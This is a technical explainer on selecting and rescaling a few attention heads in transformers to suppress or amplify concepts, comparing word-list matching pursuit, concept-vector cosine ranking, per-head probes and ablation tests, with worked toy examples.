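# Editing a few attention heads to suppress or enhance a concept in a transformer's output

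## What an attention head writes and what it means to edit one

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Given some text, it assigns each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Units called attention heads do part of this computation, and a mid-sized model has several hundred or a thousand of them. Some heads contribute mostly one kind of content, such as colours, numbers or the names of countries. Head editing means weakening, reversing or amplifying a few heads while the model runs, so that its output mentions a subject less or more. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) report that editing as few as 1% of a model's heads can do this reliably, both in text models and in vision-language models, which also receive images encoded as extra tokens. In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe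 and Ullrich (2025) use nearly the same edit but choose the heads differently.

### The running sum

A model splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, made up of several heads that run in parallel, and an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each token position on its own). Only the attention part moves information between positions. For example, when the model continues "the dachshund's sweater is", heads at the last position can read information from "sweater" and "dachshund".

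Neither part replaces the vector at a position. Both add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis of transformers on this fact and called the running sum at each position the residual stream. For layer l with H heads, the update is

r_l = r_(l−1) + (a_(l,1) + a_(l,2) + … + a_(l,H)) + m_l

where r_(l−1) is the vector that arrives from the layer below, a_(l,h) is the output of head h, and m_l is the output of the MLP block. Unrolled over all layers, the final vector is the original token vector plus everything that every head and every MLP block added on the way. To "write", in the vocabulary of this field, is simply to add a vector to that sum.

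An attention head computes its output in three steps. It first computes a short "value" vector from the residual stream at each position it can attend to. It then takes a weighted average of these vectors, using its attention pattern as the weights. Finally, it multiplies the average, which often has 64 or 128 numbers, by an output matrix to produce a vector as wide as the residual stream. Code usually combines the last step for all the heads in a layer by stacking their short vectors and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting this matrix into one block per head and adding up the separate products gives exactly the same result. Each head therefore has its own output, which one can edit without changing the outputs of the other heads in the layer.

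The residual stream is a linear sum, but its terms are not independent of one another. The MLP block and all later layers take the stream as input, so changing one head also changes what they compute and add to it.

### From the sum to words

After the last layer, the model uses the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, to score each possible next token. A token's score, called its logit, is the dot product of its row with the final vector, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one. In the largest GPT-2 model, the residual stream is 1,600 numbers wide and the matrix has 50,257 rows.

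Because the final vector is a sum, a token's score is also a sum. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) derives each head's direct contribution to that score as the dot product of the head's output with the token's unembedding row. A head whose outputs line up with the rows for "red", "pink" and "blue" raises the scores of those words whenever it is active. The derivation leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each part of the network uses it. Elhage and colleagues also leave it out, arguing that it can be folded into the neighbouring weights apart from a scaling factor. That factor depends on the whole vector, so the split into contributions is exact only if the factor is held fixed.

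A researcher can apply the unembedding matrix earlier than the model does, a technique that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist used in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and named the logit lens. The researcher takes the residual stream after an intermediate layer, such as layer 12 or 33, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix as though it were the final vector, and looks at which tokens score highest. In GPT-2, the early layers gave nonsense or crude guesses of about the right part of speech, and the guesses improved from layer to layer. After the text "model with 175", an intermediate layer ranked "million" highest and the last layer ranked a comma highest, but the true continuation was "billion". The lens therefore shows the model's provisional prediction, which may be wrong.

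*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes direct logit attribution, which applies the lens to the output of one head or one MLP block instead of the whole stream. This is the form relevant to head editing. Basile and colleagues rank heads with Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (SOMP), an algorithm that rebuilds many vectors from a few vectors chosen from a list. Their list consists of rows of the unembedding matrix.

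The lens works because layers add to the stream and so tend to keep using the same coordinates, but nothing forces them to. As *interpreting GPT* concedes, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and compute exactly the same predictions, yet yield gibberish under the lens. The post also warns that activations probably hold information that scores over tokens cannot reveal. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens gave implausible readings for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Searching for heads to edit through the unembedding matrix therefore favours those that directly raise the scores of words. A head that matters because a later layer uses its output may look like noise.

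### The edit

An edit, in the sense used from here on, multiplies the output of each selected head by a number α, the scaling coefficient, and leaves everything else as it was:

r_l = r_(l−1) + (sum of unselected heads) + α · (sum of selected heads) + m_l

At α = 1 the model is unchanged. At 0 the selected heads contribute nothing, at −1 they contribute the negative of their usual output, and above 1 they contribute more of the same. The multiplication happens during the forward pass, the run through the network that produces the next token, and requires no training. Su and colleagues note that the edit is equivalent to multiplying certain entries of the output matrices by α, so one can switch it on and off at run time or save it into a modified copy of the model.

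Inverting a head's contribution is a stronger intervention than deleting it. Suppose a colour head adds 1.5 to the score of "pink" at some position. Deleting the contribution, by setting α to 0, lowers that score by 1.5, which reduces the odds of "pink" against any token with an unchanged score by a factor of about 4.5. Inverting it, by setting α to −1, lowers the score by 3, because the head now subtracts what it used to add, and reduces the odds by a factor of about 20.

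This counts only the direct effect. Basile and colleagues observe that inversion also disturbs the information later layers receive from the head, and that indirect effect cannot be read off the unembedding matrix. α also multiplies the head's whole output vector at every token position, including anything the head writes that is unrelated to colour.

### Three meanings of "concept"

To specify a concept such as "colour" or "safety", each of these experiments starts from something a program can compute with rather than a philosophical definition.

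Basile and colleagues define a concept as a list of words. They used lists of country names, colour words, sentiment words and quantity words. They had no complete list for toxicity, so they prompted another language model, Llama 3.1, to extract offensive words from the responses of the model under study. A concept can also be a set of examples. Su and colleagues represented "reasoning" by the first 100 test questions of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. Finally, a concept can be a direction in the residual stream, called a concept vector. Researchers may compute this vector by averaging the model's activations over examples that have a property and subtracting the average over examples that lack it. Example sets and concept vectors are usually used together, since the vector is computed from the examples.

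Whether a concept is defined by a word list or a set of examples affects what an experiment can show. A list of colour words covers "pink" but not "the shade of a flamingo", so an edit that removes the listed words from captions may leave the second phrase in place. Example sets tend to cover too much. A hundred school mathematics problems share reasoning, but also numerals, the English language and the form of a question, and a vector averaged from them may point partly towards any of these.

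### How small is a small fraction

The text model in *Head Pursuit* is Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, for a total of 1,024. Eight heads are 0.8% of the total, 16 are 1.6%, and 32 are 3.1%. The 1% figure in the paper's abstract fits the 8-head edits, but many of its results come from editing 16 or 32 heads. The same percentages apply to LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the paper's main vision-language model, because its language part is Mistral-7B.

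Other models have fewer heads, so editing the same number changes a larger share of them. Gemma-2-2B, which Su and colleagues used, has 26 layers of 8 heads. The text model Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers of 28 heads, according to *MultiMed-ST* (2025), a study of medical speech translation.

| Model | Layers × heads | Total | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
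| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 × 28 | 784 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 × 8 | 208 | 3.8% | 7.7% | 15.4% |

Basile and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. The second row applies to it if it has the same layout as its text-only counterpart. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma3-12B, editing 8 heads usually worked better than editing 16 or 32, which they say is probably because these models have fewer heads than the LLaVA models. Editing the same number of heads in two models is therefore not an equivalent edit if it changes a larger share of the heads in one than in the other.

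The counts above are of query heads. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their intermediate vectors to save memory. In Qwen2.5-7B, 28 query heads share 4 sets of these vectors. Each query head still has its own attention pattern and output, so it can be edited separately.

The share of heads edited also differs from the share of weights edited, weights being the numbers a model learns in training. Attention contains only some of a model's weights, and an edit to a head's output corresponds to changing only the output matrix, one of several matrices the head uses. Su and colleagues say they intervene on approximately 0.1% of all weights. In Gemma-2-2B, their typical edit covers 5 of 208 heads, or 2.4%. Both percentages describe the same intervention, though the share of heads is more than twenty times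 the share of weights. Neither measures how much the model's output changes, which depends on how large the selected vectors are and on what later layers do with them.

### Where the idea came from

Two 2019 studies that removed attention heads made it plausible that a few heads matter a great deal while most do not. One of them, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019), examined the 48 heads in the encoder of a machine translation model, the half that processes the source sentence. The researchers multiplied each head by a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1, and continued training with a penalty on open gates. For English to Russian, they could close 38 of the 48 gates and lose only 0.15 BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. The last heads to be removed had identifiable functions. Some attended almost always to the neighbouring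 word, and others linked verbs to their subjects or objects.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set heads to zero in a trained translation model without retraining it. When they removed one head at a time, only 8 of the 96 encoder heads made a statistically significant difference, and in half of those cases the translations scored better without the head. When they removed many heads together, the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads before performance dropped sharply, and BERT, tested on text classification, could lose about 40%. These fractions are probably lower than the 38 of 48 largely because retraining lets the remaining heads adapt, although the models also differed. Head editing is closer to the harsher test without retraining, since the other heads don't adapt afterwards.

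Later work broadly supports this picture but complicates it. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds that, in a simplified theoretical model, pruning can continue until roughly one head remains for each hidden feature of the data. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) interprets the 2019 results as evidence of redundancy, but cites newer experiments in which a head's effect depended on the context and on other heads.

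Pruning is the special case α = 0, judged by its effect on translation quality or accuracy. Head editing also allows α below 0 or above 1, and is judged by the change in one kind of content. Basile and colleagues give an example from Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with human-written captions. Asked for a one-sentence caption of one photograph, the unedited LLaVA-NeXT-7B produced "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater." When they set α to −1 for the 16 heads that ranked highest for colour words, 1.6% of the total, the caption became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater." This is a single caption chosen to illustrate the method, so it is weak evidence of how often an edit removes only the intended content.

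## Choosing heads by the words they write

Basile and colleagues choose which heads to edit by comparing each head's output with a list of words. If a head contributes mainly colours, its output vectors should be close to weighted sums of the unembedding rows for colour words. They measure how much of each head's output such sums can reproduce, rank the heads by that share, and edit the highest-ranked ones. The method needs a word list and some forward passes through the model but no training, whereas the Attention Lens, an earlier extension of the logit lens to single heads, requires a separately trained probe for each head.

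### One matrix per head

The procedure starts with a set of prompts. For Mistral-7B, Basile and colleagues used questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and told the model to answer each one in one to three words. Every head writes one vector at each token of a prompt, and the researchers average these vectors over the tokens to get one vector per head and prompt. Stacking the averages for n prompts gives each head a matrix H with n rows and d columns, where d is the width of the residual stream. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so it yields 1,024 matrices. In vision-language models, the average runs over the image tokens. To select heads for country names, the researchers used only questions from the training part of TriviaQA, so no question used for selection reappeared in the evaluation.

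Averaging keeps the matrices small, but it discards information about position. Suppose the first coordinate stands for "red", and a head writes (6, 0, 0) at one of six tokens and (0, 0, 1) at the other five. Red accounts for 88% of the total squared length of the six vectors, but only 59% of the squared length of their average. A head that writes a country name only at the last token, just before the model answers, can therefore rank lower than its influence on the answer justifies.

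### Rebuilding a head from a word list

The concept dictionary D contains the rows of the unembedding matrix for the concept's words, such as "red", "blue" and "pink" for colours. SOMP approximates H from these rows, adding one word at a time.

SOMP combines two extensions of Matching Pursuit, a signal-processing algorithm that Mallat and Zhang published in 1993. Matching Pursuit finds the dictionary entry that best matches a signal, subtracts it, and repeats the search on what is left. The orthogonal version recalculates the weights of all the chosen entries after each addition. The simultaneous version chooses one shared set of entries for many signals. Here the signals are the rows of H, so SOMP searches for words that describe a head across the whole dataset.

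Let R_t, called the residual, be the part of H that remains unexplained after t iterations. This term is unrelated to the residual stream. At the start, R_0 = H and the set S_0 of chosen words is empty. Each iteration has three steps.

1. Select the word whose row matches the remainder best, summed over all samples, and add it to the set:

   p_t = argmax over j of Σ_i |D[j] · R_t[i]|,  S_(t+1) = S_t ∪ {p_t}

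2. Refit the weights of all the words chosen so far by least squares:

   W_t = argmin over W of ‖H − W D[S_(t+1)]‖

3. Compute the new remainder:

   R_(t+1) = H − W_t D[S_(t+1)]

D[j] is the row for word j, R_t[i] is the remainder for sample i, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. W_t holds one weight for each sample and chosen word, so all samples share the same set of words but can weight them differently. The refit is necessary because the rows overlap. For example, the rows for "red" and "crimson" presumably point in similar directions, so adding "crimson" to the set changes the best weight for "red".

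Basile and colleagues typically run 50 iterations. The score of a head is the share of its output that the chosen words reproduce:

explained share = 1 − ‖R_50‖² / ‖H‖²

They run SOMP on every head, sort the heads by this share, and keep the top k. In most experiments, k is fixed in advance at 8, 16 or 32.

The paper's pseudocode contains an error. It refits the weights on the old set S_t, whereas the formula in the main text uses S_(t+1). An implementation that follows the pseudocode literally refits on an empty set in the first iteration, selects the same word again in the second, and keeps taking two iterations per word, so 50 iterations yield only 25 words. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the paper's second author, gives a corrected version in which 50 iterations select 50 words.

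### A case small enough to work by hand

In a small example, the residual stream has three coordinates and the dictionary has two words, red = (1, 0, 0) and blue = (0, 1, 0). Head A writes (3, 1, 0) on the first sample and (2, 0, 1) on the second. The squared lengths of these two outputs add up to 9 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 15.

In the first iteration, red scores |3| + |2| = 5 and blue scores |1| + |0| = 1, so SOMP picks red. The least-squares weights are 3 and 2, which give the approximations (3, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0). Red explains 13/15 of the squared length, or 87%, and leaves the residuals (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). In the second iteration, red scores 0 and blue scores 1, so SOMP adds blue, and the explained share rises to 14/15, or 93%. The remaining 1/15 lies along the third coordinate, where every word vector in the dictionary is zero.

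Head B writes (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 2), which also have a total squared length of 15. Red and blue tie in the first iteration, and together they explain only 2/15, or 13%, of that total. Head A is therefore the colour head, while head B writes mostly about something other than colour.

The pseudocode in both the paper and the thesis does not subtract each head's mean output, even though "variance" normally means spread around an average. The remainder starts as H itself. Neither text gives a formula for the explained share, but the ratio of squared lengths used here is the reading that fits the pseudocode. Maiorca also describes a different method, ResiDual, whose formula does subtract a mean, so the omission from SOMP is probably deliberate.

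In the toy case, centring makes the two heads tie. Head A's mean output is (2.5, 0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it leaves (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and its negative. Centring Head B's output leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and its negative. Red and blue explain two thirds of what is left for each head. The effect is extreme because there are only two samples, but the difference between the centred and uncentred measures is general. A head that adds the same amount of "red" whatever the prompt ranks as a strong colour head without centring, but centring removes that constant contribution. The uncentred measure is defensible for choosing heads to edit, because multiplying a head's output by α changes the constant part too. However, it can rank a head high even if the head doesn't respond to the input at all.

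### The logit lens as a special case and as a rival

Basile and colleagues point out that one iteration of this procedure on one example is the logit lens. With a single example, H has one row, h, and the score of word j is |D[j] · h|. The product D[j] · h is the logit that the lens assigns to that word for the head's output, so selecting the best-matching row amounts to reading off the lens's top token.

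The equivalence holds only up to sign, because the lens picks the token with the highest logit, while SOMP uses the absolute value and so can also pick one with a strongly negative logit. The rows must also keep their original lengths, as they do in the formula. Many implementations of matching pursuit first scale every row to length one, so that a token isn't chosen merely because its row is long.

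The logit lens also offers a simpler way to select heads, which Basile and colleagues use as a baseline. They compute the logit that each head's output gives to every word on the list, take the mean for each head, and keep the k heads with the highest means. Two more invented heads show how this differs from ranking by explained share. Head C writes a large vector with a small colour component, and Head D writes the exact opposite of Head A.

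| Head | Output on the two samples | Share explained by red and blue | Mean logit of red and blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1) | 14/15 = 93% | 1.5 |
| B | (1, 0, 3), (0, 1, 2) | 2/15 = 13% | 0.5 |
| C | (2, 2, 9), (2, 2, 9) | 16/178 = 9% | 2.0 |
| D | (−3, −1, 0), (−2, 0, −1) | 14/15 = 93% | −1.5 |

Head C ranks first by mean logit, although 91% of its output is unrelated to colour. Ranking by mean logit favours heads that write large vectors, unless one rescales the outputs first, and inverting such a head changes much besides the concept. This would fit Basile and colleagues' question-answering results, in which inverting the heads with the highest country logits damaged answers about other things as much as answers about countries.

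The explained share has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the size of a head's output. If Head A's output shrank to a hundredth of its length, the share would still be 93%, but editing the head would barely change the model's output. The share also ignores sign, so Head D ties with Head A even though it lowers the scores of "red" and "blue". Setting α to −1 for Head D would make the model mention colours more often, the opposite of the intended effect. Some heads do lower the scores of particular words, and Basile and colleagues cite earlier work on heads that suppress repeated words, but they describe no check for sign. One could add such a check with little extra computation by using the explained share to find heads that write mostly about the concept, and the mean logit to see whether they raise or lower the scores of its words.

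### Labelled heads in Mistral-7B

SOMP can also describe a head without a concept chosen in advance. The dictionary is then the whole unembedding matrix, and the first words SOMP chooses describe the head. Basile and colleagues applied this to Mistral-7B on TriviaQA questions and labeled four heads. For comparison, they ran the logit lens on the same heads, recorded the five highest-scoring tokens for each question, and kept the five that occurred most often. In the table, L18.H27 means head 27 of layer 18, both numbered from 0.

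| Head | Label | First five words by SOMP | Top five tokens by the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| L18.H27 | Politics | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |
| L24.H20 | Nationality | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |
| L25.H14 | Months | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
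| L30.H28 | Numbers | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 8, u, u, n, 9 |

The logit-lens lists contain repeats. "American" appears twice, probably because the vocabulary has two tokens that look the same in print, such as the word with and without a leading space. SOMP avoids most of this repetition through subtraction. After it selects "American", it removes that direction from the remainder, so the near-duplicates "Americans" and "America" score low and "European" or "German" can be selected. The lack of subtraction does not explain why the logit-lens lists also include "breakfast" among the months and stray letters among the numbers. Those may have more to do with how the researchers aggregated the lens results. They counted how often a token reached the top five and ignored by how much. Averaging the logits over all questions first might have produced cleaner lists.

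The researchers picked the four heads as examples and based each label on their own reading of five words. "Months" and "Nationality" fit their lists well. "Politics" is a less certain label because the first word is "COVID" and three of the five logit-lens tokens also refer to the disease, its treatment or its spread. "Recent news" would fit about as well. The words also depend on the prompts. Trivia questions bring up presidents and the Soviet Union, and the same head might yield other words on source code or recipes.

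Anthropic (2026), which presents HeadVis, an interactive tool for studying attention heads, argues that heads are harder to visualise than single neurons because they are high rank, combine two different circuits and act over a whole context. "High rank" means that a head can write in many independent directions, so a list of five words covers at most five of them. One circuit determines which tokens the head attends to, and the other determines what it writes. A list of output words describes only the writing, so it doesn't distinguish a head that names months whenever a date is asked for from one that copies a month from earlier in the text.

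### Where the words come from

The words in the dictionary define the concept used for ranking, so their origin matters as much as the algorithm. Basile and colleagues took their lists of colour and sentiment words from an earlier study of multimodal models and compiled the quantity list by hand. For image classification, they used the class names.

They also tried lists that require no knowledge of the task. They prompted a second vision-language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, to give five keywords for each image, each one or two words long and naming only clearly visible content. These keywords may leave out the distinctions the task depends on. For example, "sign", "pole" and "sky" describe a photograph of a road sign without giving the sign's meaning.

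A dictionary made of class names can be very small. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has ten classes. If each name is one token, SOMP has selected every word after ten iterations, and the remaining forty add nothing. The explained share is then that of an ordinary least-squares fit to all ten rows, regardless of the order in which SOMP selected them. SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street, has the same ten digits as classes. Basile and colleagues found that the heads selected for MNIST and SVHN overlap considerably. Part of that overlap probably comes from the shared dictionary, although the images, and hence the head outputs, are different.

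A longer word list explains a larger share of any head's output, even if the words are unrelated. Mistral-7B's residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, so fifty random directions would reproduce about 1.2% of a random vector's squared length, and a greedy choice from a long list would reproduce more. Shares can therefore be compared between heads for the same list, but not between a list of ten digits and a list of two hundred countries. The paper does not report the shares of the heads it selected, so readers cannot tell whether the seventeenth head was nearly as specialised as the sixteenth.

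#### Missing and misleading words

To test the method on toxicity, Basile and colleagues used a list of offensive words that a Llama model extracted from Mistral's responses, though no such list could be complete. Their conference version names Llama 3.3 as the extractor, while their later revision and the thesis name Llama 3.1. The extraction prompt included worked examples whose sample answers list profanities alongside "vicious", taken from "vicious cycle", "failure" and "wasted". If the dictionary contains such words, a head can score well by writing negative language that isn't offensive.

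An incomplete list can still find the right heads because the rows of related words overlap. Suppose the toy dictionary has no entry for green, whose row is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Red would still explain 36% of the output of a head that writes only green, far more than it would for an unrelated head. The overlap also causes errors when a word outside the concept resembles one inside it. If "wine" lies close to "red", a head that writes about drinks ranks higher among the colour heads than it should.

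Basile and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete or noisy keyword lists can bias the selection towards spurious concepts. They still conclude from the toxicity experiment that the approach can "extrapolate a broad and consistent semantic area from a restricted list of keywords". Maiorca restates this more modestly, saying that the approach affects broader semantic areas, beyond the keywords used for selection. The second wording is easier to defend, because an edit that affects unlisted offensive words may also affect words outside the concept.

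#### Words in pieces

The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, may split a listed word into fragments such as syllables or single letters. The dictionary then includes the rows for those fragments, which also occur in thousands of unrelated words.

In Gemma3-12B, this meant that SOMP, given the full list of sentiment words, was liable to select heads that specialise in writing individual letters and are otherwise unrelated to sentiment. Basile and colleagues fixed this by keeping only the sentiment words that are a single token in Gemma3. This removes the worst false matches but shortens the list, and the dropped words are likely to be the longer and rarer ones. They describe this step only for Gemma3's sentiment list. Each model family has its own tokeniser, so the same word list yields a different dictionary in each, and a list that works in Mistral may need trimming elsewhere.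 Printing the tokens behind the selected rows before ranking any heads is a sensible precaution.

### The assumption that heads are linear

SOMP can rebuild a head's outputs only as weighted sums of word rows. Basile and colleagues list this as a limitation, since those outputs may have a nonlinear structure that sums of fixed directions capture poorly.

Maiorca's thesis includes evidence on this point from image models. It compares two estimates of how many dimensions a head's outputs occupy. The first, principal component analysis, counts the straight axes needed to account for 99% of the variance. The second, TwoNN, allows for curved surfaces. Points on a circle, for example, need two straight axes, but a single number, the angle, locates each of them. Maiorca applied both to the heads of five large image models, using 80,000 photographs. In the early layers the two estimates were close.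 Towards the output, the number of straight axes kept rising while the TwoNN estimate peaked and then fell, which indicates that later heads write vectors on increasingly curved surfaces. The most important axis explained about half of a head's variance in the early layers and only about a tenth in the late ones.

All four labelled heads in Mistral-7B are in the second half of the network, in layers 18 to 30 (the layers are numbered 0 to 31). If language models resemble these image models, the method's assumption is weakest in the layers where it finds its clearest examples. The measurements do not settle this, because a language model's heads may behave differently.

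A second experiment in the thesis shows that heads vary in how well a single direction captures their output. Maiorca compared two sets of five descriptions for each head in the last four layers of OpenCLIP-L, a model that matches images with text. One set came from TextSpan, an algorithm closely related to SOMP that uses the head's whole output, and the other used only the output's most important axis. The two sets were almost the same for head 8 of layer 22, so one direction captured nearly all of that head's output. They differed substantially for head 8 of layer 20, where they shared only a general theme.

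Curvature harms the ranking less than the descriptions. The explained share depends on whether a head's outputs stay within the space that the colour rows span, so outputs that curve inside that space don't lower it. But the ranking misses a head if only a later layer turns its information about colour into words. SOMP gives such a head a result like Head B's. Finding it requires other evidence, such as the concept vectors that Su and colleagues use or a direct test of what happens when the head is removed.

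## Choosing heads by concept vectors, probes or causal tests

No particular set of words expresses a concept such as safety or reasoning, so a word list is a poor starting point for choosing heads. Researchers have instead ranked heads by comparing their outputs with a concept vector, by training a small classifier on each head, and by changing heads and measuring the effect on the model's answers. These methods need different data and take anywhere from about a hundred forward passes to more than ten million.

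### Similarity to a concept vector

Su and colleagues rank heads by the direction in which they write. Their method, Scalable Attention Module Discovery (SAMD), which Su and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, takes a concept vector v and a set P of prompts that express the concept. The score of head h in layer l is

score(l, h) = (1/|P|) Σ_p cos(a_(l,h)(p), v)

where a_(l,h)(p) is the head's output at a fixed token position in prompt p, and |P| is the number of prompts. The cosine is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The k heads with the highest averages form the "module", the paper's term for the selected set. A single forward pass exposes the outputs of all heads, so a hundred prompts need only a hundred passes.

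To get the concept vector v for safety, Su and colleagues averaged the residual stream over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones. For reasoning, they had only a positive set, the 100 GSM8K questions, so they used its average with nothing subtracted. This definition is weaker because the residual stream is partly a sum of head outputs, and its average therefore contains whatever each head writes on every prompt. A head that always writes the same large vector pulls v towards that vector and scores well, even though its output isn't specific to reasoning. Subtracting the average over a negative set removes this constant part from v.

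For four other concepts, they took the vector from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions from a very large set. Many of these directions correspond to something recognisable, in this case "dog", "San Francisco", "yelling" and the French language. For each concept, they used the hundred or so prompts that activated its direction at more than 80% of its maximum strength. This only works if someone has trained an autoencoder for the model and described what its directions represent. Su and colleagues knew of only one public set with such descriptions, for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B.

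The last source of concept vectors is the unembedding matrix. In a vision transformer that classifies photographs, this matrix has one row per class. The row for "tabby cat" is the concept vector, and 200 training images of tabby cats make up P.

A concept vector taken from the end of the network favours heads near the end, because comparing heads with it assumes, as the logit lens does, that all layers use the same coordinates. Su and colleagues found the "tabby cat" heads mostly in the final layers, which they note agrees with earlier research in which vision models formed abstract concepts late. But their vector was a row of the unembedding matrix, which would favour late heads anyway, so the result is weak evidence of where the model recognises cats.

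To choose k, the number of heads, they plotted the average cosines in descending order and looked for a few that stood apart from the rest. This gave 5 heads for each autoencoder concept and for reasoning, 10 for safety and 3 for each image class. Unlike a fixed choice of 8, 16 or 32, the procedure adapts to the concept, but it has no numerical rule, so two researchers could choose different values of k when the curve falls smoothly.

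SAMD selected almost the same heads before and after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Su and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B on the four autoencoder concepts. Only one of the 20 head selections across the four modules differed, in the "yelling" module. They interpret this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model learns almost all its knowledge before post-training. The evidence is narrower than that claim, because SAMD ranks heads by cosine, which does not depend on length. Post-training could have doubled or halved the output of these heads without changing the ranking. Post-training is also unlikely to change what a model associates with dogs. Safety would be a harder test because post-training targets it.

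#### Direction, share and size

The explained share that Basile and colleagues use is a close relative of the cosine. If the concept dictionary contains a single row v, the share works out as

explained share = Σ_i ‖h_i‖² cos²(h_i, v) / Σ_i ‖h_i‖²

where h_i is the head's output on sample i. This is an average of squared cosines in which each sample counts in proportion to the squared length of what the head writes there. SAMD's average counts every sample equally, however much or little the head writes. Two more invented heads, again with red = (1, 0, 0), show how far the rankings can diverge.

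| Head | Output on ten samples | Average cosine with red | Share explained by red |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | (10, 0, 0) once, (0, 0, 1) nine times | 0.1 | 92% |
| F | (1, 0, 0) nine times, (0, 0, 10) once | 0.9 | 8% |

SAMD would choose Head F. But inverting Head F would reverse a small amount of red on nine samples and a large unrelated vector on the tenth. The share therefore predicts side effects better, provided the samples resemble the prompts the edited model will receive.

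Like the explained share, the cosine ignores the length of a head's output. This matters more for SAMD because its modules are small, so two heads that write almost nothing would take up 40% of a five-head module. Multiplying the cosine by the output's length gives the amount the head adds in the direction of v, which a practitioner can use to discard heads that contribute almost nothing. Ranking heads by this amount would favour those that write long vectors about many things, as ranking by the mean logit does.

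The cosine preserves sign, so SAMD would distinguish the opposite heads A and D from the earlier toy example. They tied on explained share, but their average cosines with red are 0.92 and −0.92. However, SAMD has to represent the whole concept with a single vector. A toy head that writes only "blue" has a cosine of 0 with red, whereas a word list with both colours explains all of its output.

Su and colleagues state that their score is not causal. They concede that a module may include heads the concept doesn't need or omit heads it does need, and they do not analyze how many prompts a stable ranking requires.

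### A classifier for each head

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to see whether those vectors reveal some property. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used probes to choose heads for making the language model LLaMA-7B more truthful. Their data came from TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several true and false answers. Joining every question to each of its answers gave 5,918 labelled pairs. They ran the model on each pair and recorded the short vector x that each head produces, before the output matrix, at the last token. For each head they fitted

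p(true) = sigmoid(θ · x)

on four fifths of the pairs, where θ is a list of learned weights and the sigmoid function converts any number into a probability. They then ranked the heads by accuracy on the remaining fifth.

The probe on the best head, the 18th in the 14th layer, reached 83.3% accuracy, while probes on many other heads did no better than chance. Li and colleagues put chance at 50%, but the questions have on average 4.1 false answers and 3.2 true ones, so a classifier that always answers "false" would be right about 56% of the time.

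Li and colleagues say that as few as 40 samples are enough to find the heads and the directions. With so little data, some of a thousand heads could rank highly by chance. If each sample is one labelled pair, a four-to-one split between training and validation leaves eight pairs for validation. A head with no information about truth has a 1 in 256 chance of classifying all eight correctly, so about four of 1,024 such heads would get a perfect score.

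The ranking also depends on the kind of classifier. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and feeds it information from several tokens, arguing that more accurate probes help choose better heads. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) warn that a simple probe may overlook information that is present, while a complex one may learn accidental patterns. They add that even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

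Probe accuracy is an especially poor guide to which heads to rescale. Suppose a head outputs u after true statements and −u after false ones, so that a probe could classify its outputs perfectly. Li and colleagues edit their chosen heads by adding a fixed vector, and adding u to this head's output would push the model towards "true" in both cases. Multiplying the output by 5 instead gives 5u and −5u, which widens the gap between the two cases without favouring either, and multiplying by −1 swaps the two outputs.

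### Replacing one head at a time

To find out whether a model needs a head, one can take the head away and see what happens, as Michel and colleagues did in 2019 by setting heads to zero. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, adapted the test to vision-language models. They replace a head's short vector x_h with the average of the other heads in its layer and record the change in the probability of the correct answer:

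x̃_h = (1/(H − 1)) Σ_(h′≠h) x_h′

effect(h) = p(correct answer, with x̃_h) − p(correct answer, unedited)

They average this effect separately over the questions the unedited model gets right and the ones it gets wrong. "Positive" heads are those whose replacement lowers the probability most on the questions it gets right, and "negative" heads are those whose replacement raises it most on the questions it gets wrong. None of the methods based on directions or classifiers looks for heads that make the model's answers worse.

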